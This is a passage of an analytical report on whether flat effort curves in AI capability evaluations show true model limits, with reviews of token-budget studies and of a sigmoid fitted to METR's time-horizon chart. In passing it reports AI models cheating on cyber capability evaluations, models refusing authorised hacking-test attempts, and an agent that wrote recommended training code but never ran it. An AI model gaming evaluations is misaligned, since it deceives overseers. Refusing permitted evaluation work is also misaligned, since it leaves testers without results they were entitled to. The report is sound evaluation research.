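where d is the total variation distance between the distribution of the old points and that of the new one. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With 19 held-out points and a slight drift of d = 0.05, coverage can fall from 90% to 81% at worst. With d = 0.5 it could fall to 19%, and with d near 1 the bound guarantees nothing. Scores around 70% from reinforcement learning would hardly overlap with scores around 40% from the scaffold, so d would be close to 1. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives bounds that are generally tighter, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, but this gap is also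 1 if all the new scores lie above all the old ones.

Barber and colleagues propose a remedy that gives some points more weight than others. On Australian electricity-use data, the standard method's coverage fell far below its 90% target for long periods, while their weighted version stayed close to it. The weighted method can help when a process drifts, because the most recent points resemble the next one and should count for more. After a change of technique, the evaluator has no points that resemble the next one. She could set every weight to zero without losing coverage, but the interval would then run from 0 to 100%.

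### Records that end at a plateau

Shah and colleagues write that there is always some way to improve a model's performance on a task, so elicitation has no clear endpoint. They consider requiring evaluators to put in more effort than an attacker would, adjusted for quality, but think this rule is probably too conservative to be worth following. Without an agreed endpoint, a team with a deadline is likely to stop when the curve flattens and more work no longer seems to help. We can only guess how many teams do this.

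Suppose the evaluator's rule was to stop once ten days of work had added less than half a point. Her scores first meet this condition on day 40, and they would have done so on the same day whether C₂ was 30% or 70%. Under such a rule, every completed record ends with a flat stretch. The rule doesn't bias her posterior for b, which remains the prior, because it uses only the recorded scores. But a collection of many such records is a poor guide to how long plateaus last. It will contain hardly any broken plateaus, because each team stopped when it reached one. If other people later beat the score with a different technique, the original record won't include that result.

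Under a rule like this, some slow improvement also counts as a plateau. If a scaffold still gains a point every ten days and each score is based on 2,300 fresh attempts, chance alone would push the measured gain below half a point at more than a third of the checks.

An early comparison can also count against a new technique. If reinforcement learning eventually reaches 70% but takes ten days to halve the remaining gap, it will be at 35% after ten days, still below the scaffold's 39.8%. A team that compared them then would drop the better technique.

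Some evaluators automate the decision to stop repeating attempts. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped moving. The main risk is stopping before a rare success occurs, so by default the software makes its stopping conditions five times as strict for a model that scores below 1%. The stricter conditions help an evaluator find rare successes with the technique she is using, but not with techniques she hasn't tried.

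### The same model underneath

The likelihood argument matters less the smaller t is. There is good reason to think t might be small, because every technique draws on the same trained model. For example, we would expect a model that knows little about memory bugs to do badly with any scaffold.

Knowing the first technique's ceiling, C₁, could justify a much smaller spread for the next technique's ceiling, C₂. Suppose the evaluator expected both ceilings to be around 40%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, which gives a 29% chance that C₂ reaches 60%. If the two ceilings have a correlation of 0.9, then learning that C₁ is exactly 40% reduces the standard deviation of C₂ to 1.5 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.65, and the chance falls to 11%. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls only to 27%. The correlation would have to be about 0.99 to bring the chance close to zero.

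To claim that models' ceilings with one technique are correlated with their ceilings with the next, a forecaster would need to measure both ceilings on a number of models. There seem to be no published measurements of this kind. The choice of models also matters. Strong models do better at everything, so a sample that runs from very weak models to very strong ones will show a high correlation for almost any pair of techniques. If the first ceilings have a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds, the correlation can be 0.94 even when the second ceilings have a standard deviation (t) of 1 among models with the same first ceiling. The forecaster needs to know t, which the correlation alone doesn't give her.

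Economists have a method for estimating a spread of this sort. They call a sudden change in the process behind a series of data a structural break, and the period between two breaks a regime. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, assume that the parameters of each regime come from a common distribution, whose spread they estimate from past regimes. The narrower the spread, the more information past regimes contain about the next one. Pesaran and his colleagues warn that if a new break occurs, forecasts based only on the latest regime will be biased. When they applied their method to interest rates on US Treasury bills, it forecast better than methods that ignored breaks, especially over long horizons. The spread of the common distribution has the same role as t, but they needed a history with several breaks to estimate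 it, and the evaluator's history has none. *Robust Forecasting* (2020) uses weaker assumptions, and treats a break on the date of the forecast as a case in which the data can narrow the parameters only to a set of possible values.

How similar two techniques' ceilings are probably depends on how similar the techniques are. Two scaffolds whose prompts differ by one sentence should have nearly the same ceiling, and a saturating fit may be a good forecast for variants this close. At the other extreme are techniques that give a system new information or tools. Liu (2026) argues in the theoretical preprint *LLM Capability Limits* that these can move the limit itself, while extra computing can only make use of what the system already has. In one of Liu's examples, two bits are each 0 or 1 at random, and the task is to report whether they differ. A system that sees only the first bit will be right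 half the time, however long it runs, so its token curve is flat at 50%. With a tool that reads the second bit, the same system can get every case right.

### Gradual on another axis

A gain that looks sudden on one chart may look smooth on another. Suppose each task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. A rise in the success rate from 40% to 60% then corresponds to a rise in per-step reliability from 91.2% to 95.0%, which is less than 4 points. An evaluator who had plotted per-step reliability might have seen the gain coming.

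Changing the vertical axis doesn't affect the likelihood argument, though. All the steps she recorded were taken with the scaffold, so they are no more informative about b than the task scores were. The jump also doesn't shrink much in log-odds. It is 0.60 per step, compared with 0.81 for the whole task. Scores for individual steps would let her measure the same technique more precisely and might show which steps fail.

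Suppose a researcher plotted the best score anyone had achieved with one fixed model against the date, or against the total work everyone had done on it. Each new technique would be one small step in a longer series. A curve fitted to that series would have some basis for forecasting new techniques, because the data would include changes of technique, just as data on American oil production since the shale boom include a change of drilling method. The series would need many techniques applied to the same model, so the usual charts by release date don't qualify, because they compare different models. METR's four GPT-4 scaffolds are a very short series of the right kind. Whether a longer one would look smooth is an empirical question, and the next technique could still be unlike all the previous ones.

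### The limit of 100%

No technique can score above 100%, which limits how wrong the evaluator can be. If her scaffold had levelled off at 95%, a new technique could add at most 5 points, and she could put the model's ceiling between 95% and 100% without fitting a curve. But the suite would then be so easy that it couldn't distinguish this model from a stronger one.

The limit is much less helpful at 40%. If she knew only that C* lies between 40% and 100%, and treated every value in that range as equally likely, the chance that it was at least 60% would be two in three. Lower scores leave even more room for improvement. According to Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo began at 5% on the memory bugs in CyberSecEval 2 and reached 100% with the Naptime scaffold when it could make several attempts.

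Sandberg and colleagues accept that a sigmoid forecast can be trustworthy when independent evidence fixes the final level, as when a process is certain to reach full saturation. A score of 100% on the evaluator's suite is only a cap, and techniques may never reach it. She could lower the cap by showing that some tasks are impossible, for instance because the scoring is faulty. But to bring it below 60%, she would have to show that more than 40% of the tasks are beyond this model with any technique, which is the kind of claim she was trying to establish.

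## Do measured plateaus belong to the model or to the test procedure?

A flat curve looks the same whether the model has reached the limit of its ability or the test procedure has restricted it. Testers may allow a model only one answer, cut it off at a spending limit, or stop it once it starts repeating itself. Several teams have published effort curves and described their procedures in enough detail to separate some of these causes.

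### GPT-4 at 500,000 tokens

In METR's 2024 experiment on GPT-4, the agents' performance had levelled off by the limit of 500,000 tokens per task, which METR set at ten or more times what an efficient solution would use. The simplest of the four scaffolds scored 30%. The most elaborate scored 38%. At every step, it generated eight possible actions and took the one scored highest by a second model, which was trained on 8,947 human ratings. Both scaffolds' scores had a 95% interval of about six points either way.

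METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, raising the model's abilities dramatically isn't easy. It added, "We expect substantial headroom to remain." Its estimates of the gains could be too high because METR picked tasks that it expected to separate these agents, and kept some groups of tasks only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one. They could be too low because METR could train the model only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and left out obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. The tasks also didn't focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have done less training and left more room for easy gains.

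The scores depended on the procedure too. Two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, and one of them did very poorly until METR changed how it handled long outputs and slow commands. METR allowed each agent only one answer per task, and left out some published agents because they needed several tries with feedback on each. Its token curves therefore levelled off under a one-answer rule and don't show what a second answer would have added.

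### Budgets of up to 100 million tokens

In June 2026 McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, published curves that allowed many answers and 10 to 200 times as many tokens. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, on five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, from which they used 12 very hard maths problems
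- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields
- TerminalBench, which has tasks for an agent at a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which has programming tasks from real software projects
- HealthBench, which has medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria

They also reused AISI's data from two hacking tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to find a hidden string by breaking into a system. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

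The five main benchmarks used the same simple scaffold and allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The limit was 50 million for the hacking puzzles and 100 million for the network attack. When an attempt's history grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts the scaffold told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Each model made five attempts at each task under each condition.

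The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that other evaluators usually allow and the largest budget McFadyen and colleagues tried. Where the usual budget is a range, the table gives the top of the range. The last column is the gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points, with spread | Points per tenfold increase |
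|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

On the first two benchmarks, the spread was nearly as large as the gain, so the benefit of a bigger budget varied widely.

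TerminalBench gained 1.3 points between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, which McFadyen and colleagues describe as little headroom, but that range is only about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a log scale. The gain works out to about 9 points per tenfold increase, which is closer to FrontierMath's rate than to HealthBench's. By the study's threshold of one point per tenfold increase, all six models were still improving at the 10-million limit. The range is too short for its slope to reliably predict the score at 100 million tokens, but the small gain isn't evidence of a ceiling either.

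Most of the hacking curves had not levelled off. All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens, and so were three of the five models tested on The Last Ones at 100 million. The two that had levelled off were the oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 probably levelled off because the attack was too hard for it, and Mythos Preview because it was already completing most of the steps.

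The threshold is only about 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget, so a single attempt can decide the result on a small benchmark. Each FrontierMath curve comes from 60 attempts, so one late success adds 1.7 points. The Last Ones uses five attempts of 32 steps each, so one more completed step in one attempt adds 0.6 points. A rerun of either benchmark could easily change a curve's label from "flat" to "still growing" or the reverse.

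### How the attempts ended

The curves can also flatten because attempts end early. McFadyen and colleagues used a second model to check whether the last three or more answers in a row were effectively the same, and ended the attempt if they were. An attempt stopped this way could add nothing more to the curve, even if it had budget left.

The repetition check ended most attempts. Without feedback, it stopped 98% of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam and all of them on HealthBench. HealthBench's curve stays flat up to 10 million tokens, but no attempt without feedback lasted that long. On TerminalBench, 34% of attempts without feedback used the whole budget, by far the highest share among the main benchmarks. It was also the only main benchmark on which every model was still improving.

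A model that keeps giving the same answer may have no better one, and making it start again is one way to find out. McFadyen and colleagues used the same records to compare one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate was 42% with one long attempt and 61% with ten short ones, with no increase in total tokens. The plateau in the single-attempt curve was therefore largely a limit of the test procedure.

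Splitting the budget raised scores even more on HealthBench, although its token curve was the flattest. The share of questions on which a model reached the benchmark's median score rose from 50% to 78%. Some of this gain is probably noise. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, marked the answers, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger judges had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from roughly 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors go both ways and cancel in an average. But a question counts as a success if any of its ten attempts passes, so errors that raise scores matter more than errors that lower them. The judge marked 17% of answers too high by more than 0.2. If all ten answers fell short of the threshold by 0.2 and the errors were independent, at least one would pass 84% of the time. The errors cluster on particular questions, so the true effect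 is smaller. Judge errors matter much less on Humanity's Last Exam, where the same judge accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. That error rate could explain at most half a point of the 19-point gain.

Ten short attempts don't always beat one long one. On FrontierMath, the three newest models tested did worse with ten short attempts, so an evaluator looking for a model's best performance has to try both.

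Feedback also moved some plateaus. Without it, five of the six models, including Claude Opus 4, levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam before the 5-million limit. When the scaffold gave Opus 4 feedback on whether each answer was right, its curve on the same questions was still rising at the same limit. Averaged over the six models, submitting more answers after the first added 25 points with feedback and 9 points without it. Feedback made a smaller difference on SWE-Bench Pro, and McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

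A real user may not get all of these gains. Even without feedback, the scoring gave credit if any submitted answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. Scores with feedback are a reasonable guide to what a hacker could do, because a hacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked, but someone asking an open-ended medical question has no such check.

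### Spending limits and refusals

A spending limit can flatten a curve in the same way. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran security agents built on many models, with a cap on spending per task. The agents attempted each of the 39 capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench three times. The researchers then recalculated each model's score as if the cap had been $0.80 and compared it with the score from the full run. The full-run score was 18.8 points higher for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.3 points higher for DeepSeek v4 Flash. The difference was zero for DeepSeek v4 Pro because its original run was already capped at $0.75. Kassianik and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the model can't benefit from a larger budget.

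In another test, agents used Splunk, a program for searching computer logs, to investigate a security breach. Doubling the spending cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a change with an interval of −4.9 to +6.9 points. The apparent plateau may partly reflect a separate limit of 250 messages per attempt, which 14 of 93 attempts reached at the higher cap, up from 8 at the lower cap. The extra money couldn't help those attempts once they ran out of messages.

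Refusals can hold a score near zero at any token budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench because it refused 106 of 117 attempts. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, a new run scored 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to the verification, because other things may have changed between the runs. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%. More tokens would not have raised that score, but it isn't evidence that Fable 5 was unable to solve the challenges, because an inability argument requires the model to try and fail.

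### More tokens for the same plan

A procedure can also be too narrow even when nothing cuts the attempts short. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that train a much smaller model. In its test, PostTrainBench, an agent receives a base model, a benchmark and ten hours of computing time, and has to raise the model's score. The agent chooses the data and the training method, so it does the same job as an elicitation team.

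Lim and colleagues examined 1,338 records of such agents. They counted a change of strategy whenever an agent changed its training method, data source or sequence of training stages. Only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs (2.1%) included one. Each agent used its own default method on nearly everything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually began with full supervised fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's parameters on example answers. OpenAI's Codex usually began with a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on.

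They then ran their own experiments, in which Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model. They gave one version of the agent a journal, a library of training advice, and a second agent to review its results. This version used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the plain one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, about 90% of its improvement came in the first half of its token use, and the last 11 million tokens or so added only 2.1 points. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the first half added 51.8 points and the rest added 9.8. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, the hardest of the three, roughly 14 million more tokens led to one more solved problem, which could be chance.

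The extra tokens went into new versions of the same plan, such as different learning rates and data mixes. On HumanEval, supervised fine-tuning had reached a plateau, according to the agent's journal, and the reviewing agent kept recommending reinforcement learning. The main agent wrote the code but never ran it. Across the three benchmarks, it followed all 22 suggestions that fitted its strategy and none of the 21 that would have changed it.

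To find out whether a better strategy was available, Lim and colleagues restarted three finished runs from partway through and continued each in two other ways, with the same time remaining. In one continuation they told the agent to reconsider its strategy, and in the other they told it to switch to a particular method based on reinforcement learning.

| After the branch point | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
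|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own continuation | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Told to switch to a named method | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The agent that was told to reconsider chose each time to keep its supervised fine-tuning. Switching to reinforcement learning raised the log-odds of success by 0.72 on GSM8K and 0.44 on HumanEval, compared with the agent's own continuation. The GSM8K gain is close to the 0.81 that would take the evaluator's model from 40% to the level of concern. The GSM8K case also resembles hers because the agent had a flat curve from one technique and nobody had yet tried reinforcement learning on the same model.

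The size of these gains is uncertain because each branch is a single run, and Lim and colleagues chose the branch points and the new methods after seeing how the original runs had gone. The score of 48.0% comes from 150 problems, while the two scores it is compared with come from the full test. In the 1,338 records, only 16 agents changed their training algorithm, with mixed results, and 15 of their 35 changes were returns to supervised fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a curve can be flat even when a better method is within reach, but three chosen cases can't show how often this happens.

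A much simpler fault lowered the scores in another run in the same study. A different agent had trained a larger Qwen model twice, and the two versions solved 1 and 2 of the 30 AIME problems. A settings file was unintentionally limiting every answer to 2,048 tokens. When the agent corrected it, each version solved 7.

### When the limit is real

Some plateaus would survive any technique. To identify one, an evaluator needs evidence about the tasks themselves.

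The scoring may be faulty. McFadyen and colleagues marked a sample of Humanity's Last Exam answers again with two stronger judges and found that GPT-4o mini had rejected 22 of the 184 answers the stronger judges accepted, or 12%. Nearly all of the disagreements came from 3 of the 20 questions checked, so on those questions a model could keep giving the right answer and keep failing. They also left out 3 of TerminalBench's 89 tasks because the scorer didn't reliably return a result. For tasks with an automatic scorer, the equivalent check is to submit a solution known to be correct. A faulty scorer limits the score but not the model. If the evaluator's scorer rejected 12% of correct solutions, her model's true success rate would be about 45%, and no work on the scaffold would recover the other 5 points.

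Faults in a test can also make a plateau too high. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Leaked answers also inflate scores. Kassianik and colleagues gave models the questions from the Splunk investigation, which has been public since 2017, without logs or tools. Claude Opus 4.8 still earned half of the points, and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%. Running a test without the tools it should require is a simple way to detect leaks.

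The model may also lack information, as in Liu's example of the two bits. With access to the logs and tools, Fable 5 earned 88.4% of the points. Without the logs, it mostly couldn't get the answers it didn't already know. Evaluators can check for this by supplying the missing document or tool and seeing whether the score jumps. The limit applies only to attackers who can't get the information, so its relevance depends on which attackers the evaluator is worried about. Missing information may also explain HealthBench's flat curve, because the models couldn't look anything up. McFadyen and colleagues mention it as one possible reason, along with the judge and the scaffold, but they didn't test a version with a search tool.

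A curve can also be flat because the score is already near 100%. Kassianik and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's Cybench scores under a $0.80 cap and the full budget, and found a gain of only 2.6 points, from 91.5% to 94.0%. In log-odds, this gain is about 0.38, with an interval that reaches down to zero, and is similar to the gain from METR's scaffolds. The model may still be improving in ways these challenges are too easy to measure, so it would be useful to test it on harder ones.

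If none of these explanations applies, the evaluator should look at how the attempts ended. The team that ran the test can do this easily, but others often can't. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published descriptions of how someone ran one of these benchmarks, and 42 didn't state a token limit. Only 4 stated a limit on the number of turns.

Suppose the evaluator's suite has 200 tasks and her agent solves 80 of them. Among the 120 failures, she finds 10 tasks where the scorer rejects a solution known to be correct and 20 that depend on documents no likely attacker could get. On 30 more, the agent reached its token limit or got stuck repeating itself. Dropping the 10 faulty tasks raises her score to 42%. The 20 tasks with missing documents limit the score any technique could reach to 89%. It would take 77 such tasks to bring the maximum below 60%.

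She can run the 30 interrupted tasks again with a higher limit, several fresh starts, or feedback. That leaves 60 tasks on which the agent had enough time, the right information and a working scorer, and still failed. They may be too hard for the model, or her scaffold may be limiting it. If another technique solves them, she will know the scaffold was the limit, but if it fails, a different technique might still work.

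## What happened to the sigmoid fitted to AI time horizons in early 2026?

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's chart of AI progress, and the fit could soon be checked against newer models. The chart plots progress against release date, not elicitation effort, so this case shows only what happened to a saturating curve that closely matched its data.

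The vertical axis is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that METR predicts a model will complete half the time. METR runs each model on a suite of software tasks, fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length, and finds where that curve crosses 50%. This curve is fitted to one model's results and is separate from the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted across models. In a 2025 study of long software tasks, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Unlike a success rate, a horizon has no upper limit, so any ceiling on it has to come from the curve fitted across models.

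### Fifteen models

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is a model's horizon, d is its release date, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that its own sigmoid fit put the inflection far in the future. The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues don't give the units, but the numbers make sense only in square minutes, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

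The comparison favours the sigmoid, which has three adjustable parameters while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm. On the raw scale, a 10% error on GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is 14 minutes, more than three times GPT-4's whole horizon of about 4 minutes, so the newest few models almost entirely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data they had fitted it to.

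The paper doesn't state the sigmoid's ceiling, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. *AI Doubling Rate*, an online table of METR's results, lists a time horizon of 1.8 hours for Grok 4, which came out a month after the fitted inflection. Half the ceiling was probably a little less than that, so the ceiling was probably between 3 and 3.5 hours.

Only three of the 15 models came out after the inflection, so the evidence of a slowdown was weak. Most of it came from the rise in the horizon from 2.3 hours for GPT-5 in August to 2.9 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, a pace at which it would take about ten months to double. Sandberg and colleagues also found that early sigmoid fits tend to put the inflection near the present.

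### Sigmoids multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also built a model with two parts. The first is base ability, which comes from a model's size, its data and its ordinary training. The second is reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The model multiplies them:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow their own sigmoid as a function of release date, and reasoning counts as zero for a model that has no reasoning mode or has it switched off. The fit put the inflection for base ability on 21 November 2024 and for reasoning on 6 June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattened after that. The paper's single sigmoid also levelled off, but earlier.

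A theorem in the paper explains how a series of sigmoids can pass for an exponential. It concerns a product of k sigmoids whose inflections are evenly spaced, at least 2 units apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα).

The growth rate of f is the slope of its logarithm, which is the sum of the terms 1 − σ(x − iα) for i from 1 to k. Each term is close to 1 before its sigmoid's inflection and close to 0 after it, so the growth rate is roughly the number of sigmoids that haven't yet reached their inflection. With three sigmoids spaced 4 units apart, the growth rate is 3.0 at x = 0, 2.0 at x = 6, 1.0 at x = 10 and 0.1 at x = 14.

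Ge and colleagues prove that f stays within a factor of 5 of an exponential until x = 0, and that it lies between ¼ and 1 once x has passed the last inflection. Between those two points, f keeps growing, but its growth rate falls with each inflection. On a logarithmic chart the curve gradually flattens, and a few noisy data points may not be enough to tell it from a straight line.

The theorem takes k as given, so it can't account for a technique nobody has invented yet. Such a technique would add another sigmoid to the product and raise the final level. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that progress in their model will plateau unless significant breakthroughs happen, so a forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They think only domain knowledge can settle that. They also read METR's exponential as an implicit prediction that breakthroughs will continue.

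### What METR measured next

The preprint is dated 9 February 2026, and by then METR had already published a measurement above the likely ceiling. On 19 December it had added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to the chart. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, puts the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Anthropic had released it five days after the last of the 15 models in the paper's data. If the data had included it, the horizon would have doubled between August and November, and the sign of a slowdown would have disappeared. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, 11 days after the preprint's date.

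| Model | Release | 50% horizon | In the fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.8 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.9 hours | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | On METR's chart from May 2026 | 16 hours or more | No |

The exponential forecast was also too low. A horizon of 2.9 hours in November that doubled every seven months would have reached a little under 4 hours in February and about 5 hours in May. In February the exponential and sigmoid forecasts were less than an hour apart, and METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was about three times as high as either. The sigmoid did worse over time because its forecast could hardly rise any further.

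### How far to trust the later numbers

The measurement for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Even the low end of that interval is above 3.5 hours.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how much time horizons depend on the analysis. METR had just fixed a fitting mistake that made the curves too shallow and so inflated recent models' horizons. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower them by roughly another 30%. All three reductions together would bring Opus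 4.6 down to about 3.3 hours, near the fitted ceiling. But the reductions probably overlap, and METR finds that reasonable choices generally leave the result inside its uncertainty interval.

The main problem with measuring Mythos Preview is that METR had too few tasks that were hard enough. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had already acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the newest models failed relatively few. When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. The chart could show that horizons had passed 3.5 hours, but it couldn't show whether growth slowed somewhere above 16. If later models had clustered around 20 hours, the limits of the test might have caused the plateau.

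In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the time-horizon scale. Their paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out tasks better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

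This makes the chart less reliable for progress in the GPT-4 era, when horizons were a few minutes long, but it hardly affects the sigmoid's ceiling, because the different methods nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth, which their analysis doesn't use, but they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty could change for tasks longer than the current ones.

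METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where success takes judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful.

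In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the length of task AI could handle at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, progress on messy real work could slow while time horizons on METR's tasks grow rapidly. That slowdown wouldn't support the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to METR's measurements.

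### Forecast or counterexample?

Scott Alexander made the fit his main example of a misplaced sigmoid in his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He grants that every exponential flattens eventually, but writes that "this doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". His other examples are forecasts that repeatedly predicted the flattening too early. The United Nations has kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling at the same pace. Energy forecasters kept predicting that solar power growth would level off, but it continued at the same rate each year.

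Alexander also describes a case in which the flattening was real. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, from propellers to turbojets and ramjets, with each generation replacing one that had reached its limit. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues' theorem describes a similar pattern, in which growth ends when no new component arrives. An engineer could have worked out the limit of a ramjet without fitting a curve. Alexander wants anyone who predicts a plateau in AI to provide that kind of model, with figures for things like the growth of data centres, or else to expect the trend to last about as long as it already has.

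He picked these examples because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often saturating fits fail. We also can't learn much from the METR case about a curve that has already flattened. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs while horizons were still rising quickly, so they were in the same position as the evaluator who stopped after three days. METR avoids fitting a logistic to its chart partly for this reason.

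Ge and colleagues would object to the word "forecast". They wrote in February that they were offering a plausible alternative and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they repeat that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast" but to show how fragile existing forecasts are, and they ask researchers to find better ways of evaluating AI forecasts. But the new title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, drops the earlier title's question mark and hedge.

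Ge and colleagues' point about fragility has held up well. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted several curve shapes to METR's data, including one with a ceiling. His forecasts depended a lot on the shape, and the data gave little reason to prefer one. He concluded, "Your priors rule here." That applies equally to the claim that the inflection had already passed. Ge and colleagues had written that researchers should check which models forecast better as more data came in, and their single sigmoid did badly on that test.

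### A new technique or faster gains from the same one?

The ceiling could have failed because developers found something new after November 2025, which would add another sigmoid to the two-part model. Or the existing technique could still have had far to go, which would mean that the reasoning sigmoid had a higher ceiling than the fit suggested.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) favours the second explanation. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later data. On three of the measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizons, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On this account, the important technique arrived in 2024, and Opus 4.6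 and Mythos Preview are later points on the reasoning models' line. However, none of the eight curves had a ceiling, and Epoch notes that "reasoning" covers several roughly simultaneous changes, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation at run time.

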